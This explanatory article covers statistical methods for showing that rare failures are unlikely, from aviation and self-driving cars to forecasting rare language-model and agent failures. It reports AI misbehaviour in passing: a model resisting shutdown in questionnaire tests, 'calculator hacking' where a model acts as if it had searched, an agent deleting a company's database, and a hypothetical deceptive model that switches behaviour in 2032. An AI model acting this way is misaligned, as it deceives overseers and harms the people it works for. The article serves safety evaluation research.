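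How much a clean record should reduce an assessor's suspicion of a fault also depends on how often that fault would cause a failure. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that an otherwise faultless agent has a hidden defect. After 299 trials without a failure, that chance falls to 0.03 per cent if the defect would cause an average of one failure in 50 trials, but only to 7.6 per cent if it would cause one in 1,000.

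Littlewood and Strigini give a more extreme example, in which an observer wants to conclude after a 1,000-hour test that a program has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing. They work through two priors that would justify this conclusion. Before the test, the observer would have given the program a 46 per cent chance of lasting a million hours under one prior and almost 50 per cent under the other, so the test added very little.

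Littlewood and Strigini also apply the rule of succession to methods of building software. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable product five times out of five, the chance that the sixth is also good enough is 6/7. They consider even this optimistic, because a new product is seldom just like the old ones. A vendor whose last five models all proved safe could therefore claim, from that record alone, at most a 6/7 chance that the next one will be safe.

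### One failure in a billion hours

The US Federal Aviation Administration advises that catastrophic failures in large passenger aircraft should have a probability below one in a billion per flight hour. Littlewood and Strigini note that this figure excludes software faults. They also cite a calculation that makes it look less extreme. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have roughly a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

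IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels. For a system that has to act no more than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, the standard limits the probability of failure each time the system has to act. For systems used more often or continuously, it limits dangerous failures per hour.

| Safety integrity level | Limit per demand | Limit per hour | Clean trials needed to show the limit per demand |
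|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 29 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in a million | 299 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | 2,995 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 29,956 |

Testing can in principle verify the limits per demand, but the hourly limits would take too long to test. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is ten billion hours, or more than a million years. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

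They then asked whether finding and repairing bugs would bring a program to the required failure rate sooner. Using data from an experiment with six programs, they fitted a curve to the failure rate after each repair and extended it to the required rate. The first program would need 23 bugs removed, and finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

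Large faults show up first, so the more faults a developer removes, the longer the next one takes to appear and the less its removal improves the program. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

How much redundancy improves reliability depends on whether the redundant versions fail independently. Suppose three teams write the same program separately, each version fails once in a million executions, and the system follows the majority. If the versions fail independently, two or more will fail together about three times in a trillion executions. At one execution per second, the system's chance of failing in an hour is then about 1 in 100 million. Without independence, Butler and Finelli calculate, that chance could be anything up to about 1 in 100.

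Experiments suggest that separately written versions of a program do not fail independently. Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of a program written and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make another fail. Testers also cannot show that a particular set of versions is independent enough, because measuring how often the versions fail together takes as long as testing the whole system. A company that has a second AI model check the first faces the same difficulty.

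#### The exception for rare actions

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, which matters for decisive actions. Their very large figures are for systems that receive ten or more inputs a second. A system that receives one input a month can have a much higher failure probability per input and still meet the same target per mission. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that fails at the required rate would be expected to fail once in 16 days of testing. They set this case aside because such slow systems are not usually real-time systems and tend to take longer to process each input.

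Agents also take longer per trial. The 16 days amount to about 14 million trials. At ten minutes each, that many agent trials would occupy one machine for 260 years, or 1,000 machines for about three months. That would be expensive, but it wouldn't require waiting thousands of years.

Someone would also have to judge 14 million results. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. Doubts now concern the test harness and the oracle, the procedure that decides whether a result is correct. An oracle that misses half of all failures at random doubles the number of trials needed, but if it always misses one kind of failure, no number of trials will reveal that kind.

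The lowest failure probability that anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing is practical. They also reject a common reading of their 1993 paper, that this limit is a fixed figure such as 1 in 10,000. Requirements have sometimes become stricter faster than the methods for checking them have improved. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B reactor needed a failure probability of 1 in 10 million per demand, and the one proposed for a later British reactor, the EPR, needed 1 in a billion.

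#### What certifiers do instead

Aviation authorities set no failure rate for software. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the current standard, DO-178C, gives no guidance on models that predict reliability from features of the development process, because their results did not deserve confidence. The standard calls for careful development practices, which are stricter where a failure would be worse. IEC 61508, by contrast, highly recommends statistical testing at level 4, but notes that such testing can hardly demonstrate the very highest reliability.

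Littlewood and Strigini complained in 1993 that this amounted to demanding a very low failure probability and then accepting an insufficient substitute for proof. Some people have since cited their argument to defend the practice, saying that nobody should demand an impossible proof. Littlewood and Strigini replied in a 2011 article that good practice is a reasonable way to get good software, but that there is little hard evidence of how often it succeeds.

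Littlewood and Strigini's first paper describes a different approach in British nuclear guidelines. Whatever the developers claimed, a safety analysis could never assume that critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. If a plant needed greater reliability, separate protection had to provide the rest.

### 275 million miles without a death

Even requirements less extreme than a billion hours can be hard to prove by testing. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND, calculates how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If each mile is treated as a trial, the rule of three gives 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million, or 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day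 and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Human drivers would cause three deaths on average over that distance, so a car exactly as safe would pass the test only 5 per cent of the time. Even a car that killed a tenth as many people would fail about a quarter of the time. A manufacturer therefore needs either a car far safer than it wants to prove or a much longer test.

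Estimating the death rate takes longer than showing that it is below a given level. Kalra and Paddock calculate that testers would have to observe about 96 deaths to measure the rate to within 20 per cent. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Less severe outcomes are easier to test for because they are more common. Injuries are reported 77 times per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without one would be enough to show that the injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

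In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Jones (2025) calls the 400 years "just silly". He asks why the fleet should have only 100 cars, when 100,000 cars driven an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. At that pace, the 275 million miles would take less than six months. But a fleet of that size would already be in public use, and Kalra and Paddock asked what a company could show before releasing its cars. Robotaxi companies have since gathered most of their evidence in service, with passengers and pedestrians bearing the risk.

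Strigini, whom Jones was answering, defends the conclusion on narrower grounds. The calculation assumes that neither the car nor the way people use it changes, which is normally false, but he still finds it useful as a best case, because a claim that fails even under ideal assumptions is certainly too strong. He instead criticizes Kalra and Paddock for ignoring everything about the car except its mileage, since nobody would build one without taking precautions that justify some confidence before the first mile.

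### Adding evidence from the design

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) try to give those precautions proper weight in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. Choosing a prior is difficult because an assessor may have good reasons for a few beliefs about a system, but hardly for a complete distribution over all possible failure probabilities. If the assessor fills the gaps with a convenient distribution, the result may be more optimistic than the evidence supports.

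In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor avoids this by stating only beliefs that the evidence justifies. Many priors will fit those beliefs, and the method uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion after the test.

Suppose the design evidence makes an assessor 90 per cent sure that a system's failure probability is at most 1 in 10,000, and the assessor wants to be 95 per cent sure that it is at most 1 in 1,000. The least favourable prior puts 90 per cent of the probability at exactly 1 in 10,000 and the other 10 per cent just above 1 in 1,000, where the claim is false but the test is least likely to reveal it. By Bayes' rule, 830 trials without a failure are then enough, compared with 2,995 under the rule of three.

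The assessor needs fewer trials only because they start out 90 per cent sure. An assessor who starts out 50 per cent sure needs 3,270 trials without a failure, which is more than the rule of three requires, while one who starts out 95 per cent sure needs none.

Salako and Muhammad solve the related problem of how likely a system is to get through its next occasions without a failure. Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent sure that a system has no fault at all, and it then handles 1,000 occasions correctly. By their formula, the chance that it handles the next 1,000 correctly is at least 97.4 per cent, compared with at least 90 per cent before the test. The rule of succession gives only about 50 per cent. The chance is lowest if the assessor's remaining 10 per cent of belief is all on a failure probability of about 1 in 1,400. A fault that caused failures much more often would probably have shown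 up in the test, and one that caused them much less often would probably cause none in the next 1,000 occasions.

The doubt that most weakens a claim thus differs from one claim to another, even when the evidence is similar, so Salako and Muhammad describe the method's conservatism as relative. An assessor cannot assume that a prior that was cautious for one claim will be cautious for the next.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) drops the assumption that trials are independent, and finds that when the other evidence is weak, successful trials can eventually reduce a conservative assessor's confidence. Suppose, for example, that an assessor sees a 90 per cent chance that a system's trials are independent and fail once in 10,000, and a 10 per cent chance that every trial in a series repeats the result of the first, which fails one time in 100. A clean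 run of 10,000 trials has a 37 per cent chance in the first case and a 99 per cent chance in the second. After such a run, the assessor's probability for the second case therefore rises from 10 to 23 per cent.

For self-driving cars, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) concludes that even limited prior knowledge can support useful claims. In a more guarded summary five years later, Strigini wrote that strong claims remain hard to prove and that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on how much confidence one can have beforehand.

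It is hard to say what could justify such confidence in a language model. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini argue that good development practice is mainly evidence that software has no faults, and is weak evidence of how often faulty software fails. It could therefore support confidence in a short program that checks whether a person has approved a deletion, since such a program may well have no faults. But when software samples a model's output at random, a wrong command will normally have some probability of appearing. That probability may be tiny, but careful engineering does not yet give assessors a way to estimate it.

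### Devices that work only once

Engineers already certify devices that they can never test before use, because the test would destroy them. Airbag inflators and missile motors fire only once. The United States has not exploded a nuclear warhead since 1992, but its weapons laboratories assess every year whether the stockpile would work.

For mass-produced devices, the simplest method is lot sampling. A factory makes inflators in lots from the same materials on the same machines, and engineers fire a random sample from each lot. If all 59 inflators in a sample fire correctly, the engineers can be 95 per cent confident that no more than 5 per cent of a large lot is defective. Armed forces similarly launch a few missiles from storage with instruments in place of the warhead.

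Testing a sample from a lot works because the devices differ slightly and the sample represents the rest. Copies of an AI model are identical, so they share any flaw, and testing more copies on the same case doesn't show how the model handles other cases. The situations in which the agent has to act do vary, so a tester would need a random sample of future situations, but there is no stock of them to draw from. The agent is easier to test than a missile in one respect, because a trial does not use it up.

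Engineers also test parts separately. Kalra and Paddock describe how manufacturers measure the inflation time and fill capacity of curtain airbags at different temperatures, then test the whole airbag in laboratory crashes. They contrast this with self-driving cars, which are far more complex and meet conditions that no laboratory can fully recreate. To assess warheads, engineers dismantle a sample, test components such as detonators and batteries, and use computer models to work out how the whole warhead would behave. If a device needs all ten of its parts to work, and each works 99.99 per cent of the time independently of the others, the device works about 99.9 per cent of the time.

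A neural network does not divide up this way. Training adjusts its millions or billions of numerical weights together, and there is generally no group of weights with its own specification that an engineer could test separately. Even if there were, calculating the network's reliability would require knowing how the groups interact. Reliability analysis is tractable only if the model used for it has few interacting components and their failures interact simply, according to Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation*. A company can meet this condition more easily for the equipment around an agent, such as access tokens and backups, than for the network itself.

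The third resource is margin, which lets engineers draw strong conclusions from few tests. Suppose a missile's battery must supply at least 5 volts. If engineers know only that 30 sample batteries passed, the failure probability could still be as high as about 10 per cent, by the rule of three. But if they measure the voltages and find an average of 8 with a standard deviation of half a volt, the requirement is six standard deviations below the average. If the voltages follow a bell curve, about one battery in a billion would fall that low. The true chance is less certain, because 30 measurements reveal little about the far end of the curve, but it is plainly much smaller than 10 per cent. Weapons laboratories similarly divide the margin in a warhead's performance by the uncertainty about it.

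A safety margin depends on behavior changing continuously with stress. A beam that carries ten tonnes will carry nine, so engineers can test a structure under more stress than it will meet in use and rely on it at lower levels. Littlewood and Strigini argue that software normally lacks both this continuity and an identifiable stress to increase, because it fails on particular combinations of events. An AI agent's actions can also change abruptly, even though neural networks compute continuous functions. The Princeton tests with reworded requests suggest that an agent that handles a complicated migration may mishandle a simple one whose instructions use different words.

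Long experience with small changes to a trusted design is no substitute either. An engineer who replaces one valve knows that the rest of the engine is the same, but further training can change a model's behaviour on tasks it was not meant to affect. A language model does have one continuous quantity comparable to those measured in battery tests, the probability it assigns to a wrong action. Testers can measure this probability even when the action never occurs, but to use it as a safety margin they need to know how it varies across situations they have not tried.

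## Forecasting failures rarer than any seen in testing

If an agent gets through 1,000 test cases without a failure, counting failures gives an upper bound of 0.3 per cent on its failure rate, so it could still fail 300 times over the next 100,000 cases. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which came mainly from Anthropic, instead measures how close the model came to failing on each test case and extrapolates from the cases where it came closest. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare behaviors* explains the worry behind the work, which was that a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals) might fail thousands of times in testing and then work after a million attempts in the real world.

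### How close each input comes to failure

An input is everything the model receives before it responds. For a chatbot that may be one question, and for an agent it is the whole transcript up to the moment of decision. An input's elicitation probability is the chance that a newly sampled response to it shows a given behaviour. If the behaviour is a failure, and its probability is 1 in 50 for one input and 1 in a billion for another, the model will probably pass a single test on each, although it is far more likely to fail on the first.

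A tester can measure this probability in two ways. The first is to sample many outputs and count how many show the behaviour. This catches the behaviour in any wording, but 100 samples will usually miss it if its probability is far below 1 per cent. The second is to pick one exact output and multiply the probabilities that the model assigns to its tokens. This takes a single pass through the model and works even for probabilities of one in a billion, but it leaves out every other wording with the same effect. Jones and colleagues mostly used the second way, with a fixed sentence or a keyword within it.

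### Fitting the line and extending it

The forecast then takes five steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each of m test inputs.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which is higher for riskier inputs.
3. Rank the scores and estimate how rare the top ten are. The highest of 1,000 scores counts as one that 1 input in 1,001 reaches, the second highest as one that 2 in 1,001 reach, and so on. This share, S, is the survival probability.
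4. Fit a straight line through the ten points, log S = aψ + b. The slope a is negative, because fewer inputs reach higher scores.
5. Extend the line to the score that one input in n exceeds. Setting S = 1/n gives −log n = aψ + b, so ψ = −(log n + b)/a. Converting this score back to a probability gives the forecast.

Jones and colleagues print the last formula with a minus sign before b, which does not follow from their previous line. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the correct version.

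Each probability can be written as one in a power of ten, so that one in a million has the exponent 6 and one in 10,000 the exponent 4. A straight line on the double-logarithmic scale means that this exponent shrinks by the same factor every time the inputs become ten times rarer. Suppose the top 1 per cent of test inputs reach a probability of one in a million and the top 0.1 per cent reach one in 10,000. The exponent has fallen from 6 to 4, so the forecast multiplies it by two thirds for each further tenfold increase in rarity.

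| Share of inputs that reach the probability | Exponent | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 6 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | 1.7% |

The worst of 100,000 inputs should therefore have about a 1.7 per cent chance of producing the failure, although no test input came anywhere near that. (With the misprinted sign, the same data would give 99.6 per cent.)

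According to extreme value theory, which engineers use to estimate floods higher than any on record, the highest of many independent quantities tends, under fairly general conditions, to follow one of three distributions. In one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the share of inputs above a given high score falls by a roughly constant factor each time the score rises by a fixed amount. The logarithm of the share then follows a nearly straight line, so a tester needs only the line's slope and intercept, and can ignore how the ordinary inputs are distributed.

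The theory does not determine which of the three shapes applies, or how far into the tail the line becomes straight. Jones and colleagues argue for the Gumbel shape partly by analogy with training. A language model's errors fall regularly as its developer uses more computation to train it, and trying more inputs, like training, is a kind of search. The analogy is suggestive at best, so the case for the method depends on how accurate its forecasts are.

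Small differences near the end of the measured range also change the forecast greatly. If the top 0.1 per cent of inputs in the example had reached one in 100,000 instead of one in 10,000, the forecast for the worst of 100,000 inputs would be 0.03 per cent. If they had reached one in 1,000, it would be 18 per cent. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this effect, but ten is still a small number.

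### Many copies acting once, or one occasion ever

Jones and colleagues use the line for three forecasts. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n inputs, which is 1.7 per cent in the example. Behaviour frequency is the share of inputs whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. If the threshold is 50 per cent, the example's line must be extended to about one input in 2.4 billion to reach it. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model responds once to each of the n inputs, or 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

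In the example, the aggregate risk over 100,000 inputs is about 12 per cent, seven times the worst-query risk, because many small probabilities add up. Jones and colleagues also found in their data that the aggregate risk could be high even when no single input was likely to produce the failure.

For decisive actions, a vendor needs to know the aggregate risk. If 100,000 customers each have the agent perform one irreversible migration, all in slightly different situations, the vendor faces a 12 per cent chance of at least one disaster.

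A company that will face only one such occasion needs to know the agent's failure probability, which is the average elicitation probability over the situations it might meet. The same line gives about 1.3 in a million. More than 90 per cent of that figure comes from situations rarer than one in 1,000, which the test did not reach, so even this company depends on extrapolation.

Worst-query risk matters most when someone can choose the input, such as an attacker who tries 100,000 prompts and keeps the best. Behaviour frequency measures how often an agent will meet a situation in which it routinely fails. A realistic rehearsal would probably expose that kind of failure.

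### Tests on the models of 2024

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both, which had not been trained to act as assistants. For each of 19 pieces of dangerous chemical or biological information, another model wrote 100,000 questions intended to elicit it. The researchers used sets of 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the worst-query risk in separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000.

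The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. A simpler baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, was off by 2.4 powers of ten, a factor of about 250. The baseline was also more dangerous because it underestimated the risk in 72 per cent of cases, compared with 34 per cent for the line. A factor of 50 can be a small absolute error when the forecast and actual probabilities are both tiny, and the forecasts missed by less than two percentage points on average.

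Overall, 72 per cent of the line's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. In the setting that Jones and colleagues highlight, forecasting from 900 questions to 90,000, the figure was 86 per cent. But if the 72 per cent and the average error of 1.7 refer to the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent must have been wrong by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten, or a factor of about 3,000. Someone making a single forecast for a decisive action has no obvious way to know which group the forecast belongs to.

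The line's advantage was greatest for behaviour frequency, where its average error was 0.8 powers of ten, compared with 3.7 for the baseline. For aggregate risk, the errors were 1.3 powers of ten for the line and 2.5 for the baseline. Forecasting behaviour frequency requires estimating how rare the inputs that reach a given threshold are, and a modest error in the height of the tail leads to a huge error in that estimate.

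Most of these results concern the probability of one fixed sentence, which is a poor measure of harm. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 questions and counted every answer that contained the key information. The forecasts were within a factor of about 1.5 on average. When the highest rate for any single question was below 50 per cent in the test but above it in the larger set, the forecast predicted this three times out of four. This is the most encouraging result in the study, but it covers only 10,000 questions and failures common enough to appear in a few hundred samples.

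In the same study, the researchers also tried to forecast misaligned actions. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions with which a developer sets up an assistant, and asked it questions with two possible answers, one of them misaligned, such as resisting a shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of choosing the misaligned answer were off by 0.06 powers of ten, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. But that answer was often fairly likely already, which leaves less room for error on this scale. On questions where no test prompt had raised its probability above 50 per cent, the error was 0.19 for the forecasts and 0.28 for the baseline. The model was also only choosing answers in a questionnaire, which is quite different from running a command.

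### Newer models and agents that act

Later results were less favourable. Schwarzer and Niekum applied the method to eleven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. They used prompts labelled as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and counted a response as a failure if it began with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models. In one set of prompts, which they chose to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60, although they were extrapolating only from 250 prompts to 2,050.

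*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) was more successful at forecasting the worst case among reworded harmful requests, but its deployment set was only slightly more than twice the size of its test set.

There is even less evidence about forecasts of agents' actions. Schwarzer and Niekum believe they were the first to apply this kind of forecast outside language-model behaviour. Their agent was a small neural network that moved through a grid towards a goal while avoiding traps. They deliberately made traps so rare (about 0.15 per cent) that a test of 96 layouts would usually contain none, while a deployment of 1,920 would contain about three, so the forecasts were too low. This result confirms a weakness of the method, but it cannot show how often that weakness would matter for an agent with access to a company's servers.

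Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) came closest to checking forecasts against real use, though with a different approach. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, they had an unreleased OpenAI model write the next response in recent ChatGPT conversations and counted how often it misbehaved. After the release, they counted again in real traffic. Across three releases in the GPT-5 series and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rate in real traffic.

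The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the actual rate was 21 times as high, at 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between the simulation and the live system. Across all misbehaviours, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were on average no better than assuming that each would stay as common as in the previous model, though they were better where the rate actually changed.

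Williams and colleagues then simulated coding agents, using about 120,000 records of work by OpenAI employees. Running a new agent on live systems could cause the damage they wanted to forecast, so a second model simulated the tools' responses, using a copy of the code and records of earlier calls. Another model did no better than chance at telling the simulated runs from real ones. In these simulations, GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as it had in real use.

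This makes it possible to obtain the realistic test inputs that any forecast about agents needs. But a failure still has to occur in testing before it can be counted. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a million simulated ones. Its chance of appearing is about 10 per cent. An obvious next step would be to combine their simulated inputs with a measure of near misses, which would test whether the straight line holds for the kind of action that destroyed PocketOS's database.

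### When the tail bends or a rare case is missing

Schwarzer and Niekum attribute part of the forecasts' error to chance, since the top ten scores depend on which inputs happened to be in the test. This chance error tends to make forecasts too high, because the top score in a sample is typically rarer than the method assumes. That may be why Jones and colleagues overestimated the risk about two times in three.

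The rest of the error depends on the model. The forecast is too low if the riskiest inputs get worse faster than a straight line predicts, and too high if they level off. For instance, the extremes of a normal distribution approach a Gumbel distribution in the limit, but the tail still curves in the range a tester can sample. Developers therefore can't treat the method's tendency to overestimate as a safety margin, because it may underestimate the risk for another model or another kind of failure.

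The most serious error arises when a test contains no examples of a rare, dangerous kind of input. Suppose that, in the earlier example, one input in 10,000 is of this kind and has a 50 per cent chance of producing the failure, while all the others follow the line. A test of 1,000 inputs has a 90 per cent chance of missing the dangerous kind, in which case the forecast for the worst of 100,000 inputs remains 1.7 per cent. Those 100,000 inputs will contain about ten of the dangerous kind, so the true worst case is 50 per cent and the aggregate risk is above 99 per cent instead of 12 per cent.

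Decisive actions seem especially prone to this. The deletion at PocketOS required an unusual combination of circumstances. Thousands of ordinary coding-agent sessions might include some near misses but none with that combination, and their scores may contain no information about it.

Schwarzer and Niekum change the model, rather than the forecasting method, to make its failures easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small set representing testing and a large one representing deployment, use the model's results on the small set to forecast its failures on the large one, and train the model to reduce the forecast error. In the grid with traps, this cut the squared error by a factor of 14. It also cut the agent's worst loss, measured against the best possible route, by more than two-thirds. Ordinary training for better performance reduced the forecast error about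 as much. But when the researchers added a simple correction to both forecasts, the new method did twice as well.

Training a model to be more predictable can make it worse, because a model that fails consistently is also predictable. In another experiment, a language model had to keep a password secret, and without a safeguard this training raised the highest chance of a leak from about 11 per cent to over 50 per cent. With the safeguard, which blocks changes that would make an input riskier, that chance fell to almost zero. But the training sets have to contain the rare kind of input, so the method cannot straighten the tail for a danger that developers have not thought to include.

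All of these forecasts also assume that test inputs come from the same distribution as inputs in deployment. Jones and colleagues guaranteed this by drawing both from one pool. When Schwarzer and Niekum drew the test prompts in the password game only from the mildest family of attacks, the squared error more than quadrupled. They also prove that if the deployment is large enough, the worst cases in two sets of inputs can differ by any amount, even when the sets are almost indistinguishable by standard measures.

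### Failures that give no partial warning

The method relies on near misses, which are test inputs with a small but measurable chance of failure. Risk has to rise gradually from one input to the next, so that some near misses appear before any input has a large chance of failure. Language models often behave this way. Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests and found that Llama 3.1 8B gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them, though it had failed on only 1.6 per cent when it gave its single most likely answer. With Olmo 3 7B, however, 82 per cent of the requests produced no harmful answer. By the rule of three, the chance of a harmful answer to each of these requests could be anywhere from zero to 3 in 10,000, so the samples can't show a forecaster which of them are near misses.

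The probability of a rare action is harder to measure in agents, because they usually reason in writing before they act. Once an agent has written that a volume belongs to the staging environment, it may be almost certain to delete it. Before the agent starts reasoning, the probability of deletion is a sum over every chain of reasoning that could lead to it, which a single pass through the model can't calculate. Repeated sampling can estimate the sum, but a failure that happens once in a million runs takes about a million runs to observe.

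Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, suggest that the straight line may reflect differences between the prompts in a dataset more than variation in a model's outputs in a given situation. Their own method extrapolates for one fixed prompt, which is closer to what someone facing a single known occasion needs. They use a small model, Qwen 3 4B, and a copy of it that has lost its tendency to refuse. At each token they blend the two models' raw scores for the possible next tokens. As the original model's share increases, the logarithm of the blend's rate of compliance with a harmful request falls roughly linearly. They measure that rate in blends where compliance is common, then extend the line to estimate the rate for the original model.

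This method matched direct sampling at identifying which prompts the original model would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts, using up to 30 times fewer runs. The test only sorted prompts into two groups, so it does not establish that the estimated probabilities are accurate. The method also requires a second model in which the failure is common. For harmful requests, developers can create one by removing the original model's refusals. It is less clear how they would make a model that carelessly deletes databases in the same way the original would, only more often.

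Some failures may be impossible to forecast with either method. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on work at the Alignment Research Center, Hilton (2025) gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. The elicitation probability could then be practically zero for every input from before 2032 and close to 100 per cent for every input after the change. The ten highest scores from before 2032 would still define a line, but it would have nothing to do with the failure. An ordinary bug can follow the same pattern, for instance if an agent deletes the wrong month's records because it always misreads one date format. For such cases, Hilton thinks examining a model's internal workings is more promising than testing its outputs.

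## Finding rare failures by searching for them

If an agent is more likely to fail in some situations than in others, a tester can run most of the trials in those situations instead of waiting for rare failures to turn up by chance. The tester then corrects the estimated failure rate to account for how often those situations normally occur. Statisticians call this importance sampling.

Suppose an agent deletes old storage volumes and goes wrong only when two volumes have the same name. One job in 100,000 has duplicate names, and the agent deletes the wrong volume in a tenth of those jobs, so it fails in one job in a million. A tester who picked jobs at random would need a million trials, on average, to see one failure. If the tester instead sets up 1,000 jobs with duplicate names, about 100 will fail. Each failure counts as 1/100,000 of a failure, because jobs with duplicate names are 100,000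 times as common in the test as in real use. The weighted total is 0.001, and dividing it by the 1,000 trials gives one in a million.

In general, the tester draws each case x from a proposal distribution q instead of the real distribution p, and weights each failure by p(x)/q(x). The estimate is the average of these weighted results over all trials. In the example, the estimate's standard error is a little under 10 per cent, and random testing would need about 111 million trials to be as precise.

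The weights are only as accurate as the tester's knowledge of how often each condition occurs in real use. If duplicate names actually occur in one job in 10,000, the failure probability is ten times the estimate, and running more trials with duplicate names will not reveal the mistake.

### How a search can give a confident underestimate

Now suppose the agent has another fault, which makes it delete a volume that contains its own backups in one job in 100,000. The true failure probability is now 11 in a million, but a tester who tries only duplicate names will still estimate about one in a million. The 95 per cent confidence interval will be about 0.8 to 1.2 in a million, because the standard error reflects only the failures that the test could produce.

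Importance sampling is unbiased, meaning its estimates are right on average over many repetitions, only if every case that can fail has some chance of appearing in the test. If that chance is very small, most individual estimates can still be far off. Suppose the tester draws one trial in 1,000 from ordinary jobs and the rest from jobs with duplicate names. A failure in an ordinary job then has a weight of 1,000. A test of 1,000 trials has only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of including the backup failure. If it does, the estimate jumps to about 100 per cent, and otherwise it stays near one in a million. The average over all possible tests is the correct 11 in a million, but nearly every tester would report a figure 11 times too low.

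### A failure predictor trained on weaker agents

In this example, the tester already knew which jobs were dangerous. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) at DeepMind instead trained a neural network to find the dangerous cases. This early application of importance sampling to trained agents used two simulated tasks. In one, an agent drove a car round a track whose shape varied from run to run, and failed if it hit a wall. In the other, an agent controlled a humanoid body that started in varying poses and had to stay on its feet.

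A predictor needs examples of failure, and a good agent provides very few. After about 300,000 training runs, the typical humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 runs. Uesato and colleagues therefore trained the predictor on records from earlier versions of the same agent, which had failed much more often. They already had these records from training, so they did not have to collect extra data. The predictor only had to distinguish more dangerous starting conditions from less dangerous ones, even if its estimates of the final agent's failure probability were wrong.

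Each search drew a batch of starting conditions from the real distribution, ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. This took about five runs instead of 1,000 for the median driving agent, a 198-fold reduction, and 33 runs instead of 110,000 for the median humanoid agent, a 3,100-fold reduction. The expected time to find a fall dropped from 77 hours to six minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

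The predictor-based method reduced the number of runs much less when the goal was to estimate the failure probability, because a search can end after one failure but an estimate has to account for all of them. To get within a factor of three of the true value 95 per cent of the time, the method needed 750 runs instead of 11,000 for driving (14 times fewer) and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid (34 times fewer).

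For these estimates, Uesato and colleagues accepted each starting condition with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted risk. They therefore kept one in ten of the conditions with a 1 per cent risk and one in 100 of those with a risk of 1 in 10,000. They then divided each failure by that probability. If the predictor is accurate, this rule gives the estimate the lowest possible variance. It also leaves some trials for low-risk conditions, which may be common enough to cause many of the failures in real use.

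They also used the method to choose among 50 versions of the humanoid agent. After 500,000 random runs, 36 had never failed, so random testing could not rank them. The predictor-based method quickly found the weaker ones, and the version chosen with it was more than three times as reliable.

Uesato and colleagues argue that the predictor covered every important kind of failure, because their estimates were accurate and would have been erratic if it had neglected one. But they knew the estimates were accurate only because they had also run the agents five million times on the driving task and 20 million times on the humanoid task. Testers who use this method because so many runs are impractical can't make the same check. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate will often be too low if the predictor rates some dangerous conditions as safe, and that the method is insufficient if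 the final agent fails in ways its predecessors did not.

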